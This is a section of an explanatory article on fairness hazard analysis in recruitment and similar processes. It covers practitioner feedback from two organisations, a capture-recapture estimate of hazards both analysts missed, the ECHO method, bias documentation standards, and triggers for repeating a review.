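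Only four of the 29 hazards involved AI, so a review of the AI tools alone would have missed most of them. In one of the four, a candidate might find the interview questions familiar after preparing with the same language model that the university used to write them. Most of the other hazards came from ordinary procedures. At Organisation A, reviewers might judge CVs differently when they were tired, and some applicants might learn the screening questions in advance. At Organisation B, senior members could dominate a selection committee.

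The leaked questions also don't fit any of the eight types of bias well, so an analyst shouldn't stop after finding one example of each.

### What the practitioners accepted and rejected

The participant from Organisation A accepted most of the hazards as realistic and thought the analysts had missed nothing important. She agreed that a CV's layout could influence reviewers, but rejected the proposed remedy, a standard application template. She thought it would be too impersonal for her company, and said it meant "you're already policing in the first encounter".

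This is a good reason to separate the aim of a mitigation from its form. The company could let applicants send any CV they like and have an assistant copy the relevant facts into a table for the reviewers. Reviewers would then see every application in the same layout, though the assistant could make copying mistakes.

The participants from Organisation B corrected the analysis more often. They rejected one hazard, that nobody was responsible for overseeing recruitment, because a manager already had to approve each stage. They also pointed out that some staffing decisions happen informally, in what they called the "messy world around these processes". The analysts had missed this problem, and a hazard analysis can't find unfairness in a step missing from its diagram.

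Organisation B already used many of the proposed safeguards, such as breaks between interviews, without thinking of them as protection against bias. A manager who sees the breaks only as lost time might remove them when simplifying the process. The participants also liked the idea of committee members writing down their own assessments before the discussion, so that quieter people's views would count.

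Practitioners at Organisation A named the cost and the extra work for candidates as the main barriers. Practitioners at Organisation B mentioned the difficulty of scheduling meetings for a large committee, limited access to specialised recruitment networks, and practices that individual managers handle informally. They also doubted that detailed criteria could standardise judgements about a person's qualities.

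These reactions are evidence that the method produces plausible findings, but they come from only three people, who all worked in or managed human resources. No job applicants took part. The analysts included the person who led the method's development, and the participants may have been polite to researchers they had already helped.

Broccia and colleagues also didn't implement the mitigations, so the study gives no evidence that the method makes hiring fairer. It doesn't show that the risk ratings help a team set priorities either, because the analysts proposed a mitigation for every hazard, regardless of its rating.

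### How many hazards both analysts missed

In each organisation, fewer than half of the hazards on the final list came from both analysts. This overlap can be used to estimate how many hazards neither analyst found. Broccia and colleagues did not make this estimate, so the calculation below is an addition based on their counts.

It uses the capture-recapture method, which biologists developed for counting animals. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If half of the next day's catch of 100 are marked, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake, so there are about 200. Software engineers apply the same reasoning to inspections, with two reviewers in place of two catches. If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ faults, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is:

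N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In Organisation A, one analyst found 9 hazards and the other found 13, with 7 in common. In Organisation B, they found 9 and 11, with 6 in common.

Organisation A: 9 × 13 / 7 ≈ 16.7

Organisation B: 9 × 11 / 6 = 16.5

Both estimates are about 17. The final lists have 15 and 14 hazards, so the analysts probably both missed two or three in each organisation.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

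- The analysts searched independently. They worked separately, but both knew the method well and may have looked for the same things. This would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.
- All hazards were equally easy to find. In practice, both analysts will tend to find the obvious ones, which also makes the estimate too low.
- The analysts matched their findings correctly. If they had counted one of the seven shared hazards in Organisation A as two different ones, the list would have 16 hazards and the estimate would be 19.5.
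- Every item on the list is a real hazard. Without the one that Organisation B rejected, the estimate there falls to between about 15 and 16, depending on who found it.
- Both analysts had a chance of finding every hazard. They had none of finding the informal decisions at Organisation B, because these weren't in the diagram.

With such small numbers, the estimate is useful mainly as a warning against relying on one reviewer. If the total was about 17, each analyst found roughly half to three quarters of the hazards. A third analyst with similar skills might find one or two more. Someone with a different background would probably be a better choice, because they might find hazards that the estimate doesn't include.

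A team can do the same calculation on its own review if the reviewers keep their original lists. If two reviewers find 8 hazards each and only 2 are the same, the estimated total is 32. Together they have found only 14, so they should keep looking.

### Differences that may be justified

One of the eight hazards in the made-up hiring process was that the AI ranking gave higher scores to applicants from highly ranked universities. The analysts rated its impact as "none" because the employer wanted this preference. They recorded the hazard but planned no mitigation.

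This rating is doubtful. The scale requires a difference to be both intentional and justified, and an employer's wish shows only that it is intentional. The three questions for judging a design also apply here. The preference consistently favours people who could get into such universities and afford them, and it can keep others from getting a job. The employer could probably test applicants' skills directly instead. Unless the employer has evidence that the university's rank predicts good work better than such a test, the hazard should get a real rating.

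Rating an impact as "none" is the most important choice in the matrix because it makes the risk "none" at any likelihood. Someone outside the team that benefits from the difference should therefore approve each "none" rating, and the team should record its evidence.

In a similar case, the participant from Organisation A said that if a job description requires an extrovert, someone who isn't extroverted is not qualified. This is true only if the job needs an extrovert. For a sales job, the company could replace "extrovert" with what the person has to do, such as phoning 20 strangers a day, and let quiet people decide whether they can do it.

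Broccia and colleagues recommend keeping a third category for unfairness that remains after the team has done what it reasonably can. For example, in a small town, both of a firm's interviewers may know most of the applicants. The firm can make the interviewers declare friendships and write down the reasons for their decisions, but it can't completely remove the risk of favoritism. Recording this as a remaining risk is better than calling it inevitable, because a later reviewer can check whether the firm now has other options.

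### Who should take part

The people who do the work should help from the beginning, not only comment on the finished analysis. They know which safeguards exist and which steps people skip. Interviewers can ask them to describe the last time they didn't follow the procedure.

The team also needs someone who knows how bias arises and someone unfamiliar with the process. Broccia and colleagues borrow the term "smart ignoramus" for this outsider, who questions what everyone else takes for granted. At the university, for instance, an outsider might ask why student assistant jobs aren't advertised.

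People who are subject to the decisions should also take part, although they didn't in the trials. A rejected applicant may know that the online form timed out while she was looking for her certificates, a problem the HR department never sees. The organisation should pay these people for their time and let them comment without revealing their names to whoever decides on future applications.

The people who can approve changes need to join by step 4. Otherwise the analysts may spend a day designing a second interview that the organisation can't afford.

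### ECHO, which starts from types of bias and asks about harm

Fairness Hazard Analysis needs a process to examine. A team that has only an idea for a system could use ECHO, a method by Tantalaki and colleagues that asks people what harm a given type of bias might cause. It works as follows:

1. A language model suggests who might affect the system or be affected by it, and the researchers choose from its list.
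2. For each type of bias, the model writes a short scenario, which the researchers adapt to each of these people or groups.
3. Participants read scenarios and choose up to two harms from a list, such as losing an opportunity or feeling alienated.
4. The researchers put the most common answers in a table, with the people affected in the rows and the types of bias in the columns.

Tantalaki and colleagues tried this on hiring and diagnosing disease, with 251 students and GPT-4 as respondents. They used five types of bias, including deployment bias, which is not in the list of eight. About 16 people judged each scenario. When a hiring system had been tested on unrepresentative data, 72% thought that applicants could lose opportunities. When a diagnostic model was too simple, 80% thought that patients' health and well-being could suffer.

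These answers are fairly predictable, and the evidence for finer distinctions is weak. Only one of eight comparisons gave strong evidence that participants chose different harms for different types of bias. Four others met only the researchers' lenient threshold (p < 0.10). Across those five comparisons, the researchers highlighted 23 of 205 combinations of a bias and a harm as linked. At their threshold, chance alone would produce about ten such links.

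The students may also have misunderstood whose harm they were judging. For most types of bias, at least half said that the hospital itself would suffer "diminished health and well-being". Tantalaki and colleagues interpret this as damage to its reputation, but the students may have been thinking of the patients.

ECHO participants are told that a bias exists and asked what could follow, so the method can't reveal where a project is biased. Analysts use Fairness Hazard Analysis to look for places where bias could arise, but in the trials they judged the severity themselves.

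A team could combine them by using scenarios in step 3. For example, before rating the hazard about foreign degrees, it could describe the situation to ten immigrants who have looked for work and ask how it would affect them. Their answers would be more relevant than those of students imagining themselves as applicants. The team should also keep severe harms that only one person mentions, because a majority vote can exclude them.

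### What to document

The record of a review should include the version of the process diagram the analysts used, each analyst's original list, and the ratings with the reasons for them. It should also include the hazards the team rejected, so that the next reviewers don't repeat the same argument. Each confirmed fault can have its own four-field record, and each mitigation needs a person responsible and a date.

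Several standards cover this kind of documentation. One is IEEE 7003-2024, a free standard on bias in algorithms that the engineers' association IEEE (2025) published in January 2025. It includes guidance on how to choose data for checking a system and how to state the limits within which the system has been designed and validated. For example, a hospital could state that its bed predictions are not for deciding admissions.

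According to the IEEE working group, the standard centres on a "bias profile", a record of how a team has dealt with bias in a system. The group distinguishes "productive" bias, which usefully guides a system's decisions, from harmful bias. For example, a preference for qualified candidates when hiring electricians would be productive. This distinction is similar to the one between justified and unfair differences, and a team should support it with evidence in the same way.

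Ceccon and colleagues propose a "Data Bias Profile", a set of measurements of the bias in a dataset, and call on other researchers to expand and test it. It could form part of a project's bias profile, but it wouldn't cover a badly designed form or a committee that ignores its junior members.

Some international standards have related aims:

- ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and societies. ISO/IEC (2025) describes it as covering when to make such assessments, how to do so and how to document them.
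- ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024 concerns the treatment of unwanted bias in machine learning. The summary of ISO/IEC (2024) mentions test plans, monitoring and the documentation of decisions. It covers only classification and regression, which means predicting categories and numbers, so a team with a chatbot will need something else as well.
- ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021 includes several fairness measures and a chapter on treating bias throughout a system's life. The contents list in CEN/CLC (2023), the European edition, has entries for experts from different disciplines, stakeholders and acceptance criteria.

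A small team could start with the free IEEE standard and use the others to look for gaps, without having to adopt them all.

The team should also decide early who may read the record. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that sells help with the IEEE standard, offers "privileged" bias testing, which may let a client keep the results out of court. Whatever a company's lawyers advise, the developers need enough detail to fix the faults, and people harmed by a decision need an explanation they can challenge.

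### When to repeat the review

Broccia and colleagues advise revisiting the hazards when the process changes or new evidence appears. The standard on impact assessments also asks organisations to review their assessments periodically and to write down what triggers a new one, according to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The triggers below are suggestions.

| Change | Example | Where to start |
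|---|---|---|
| New purpose | Managers start using bed predictions to decide whom to admit | The requirements, then the whole process |
| New users | A company starts recruiting in another country | Forms, training data and test cases |
| New model or data | The supplier replaces its language model | Fairness tests, then each decision that uses the model's output |
| New rule | An employer stops requiring a degree | Screening criteria, and labels from before the change |
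| New safeguard | A second recruiter checks every rejection | The changed step and the decision after it |
| Complaint or odd result | Few older people finish an application | The step where they stop |

Most of these changes don't require a full new review. The notes from step 3 show which later decisions each hazard could affect, so the team can start at the changed step and follow its effects. For example, if a company changes only where it advertises jobs, it should check who applies and whether its screening suits them, but it probably doesn't need to reconsider how the committee votes.

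Using a system for a new purpose can make a previously harmless error serious. Overestimating a patient's stay may only leave a bed empty if the hospital uses the estimate for planning, but it could lead managers to deny that patient a bed if they use it to decide admissions.

Some changes happen too slowly for anyone to notice that a review is needed. A company's applicants may become older, or its recruiters may come to trust an AI ranking so much that they stop reading the CVs. Scheduling regular reviews, perhaps once a year for a system that affects people's jobs or health, would catch some of these changes. The reviewers should watch people at work as well as reread the diagram, because a recruiter who rejects 40 applicants in ten minutes is no longer doing the "human review" that the diagram shows.
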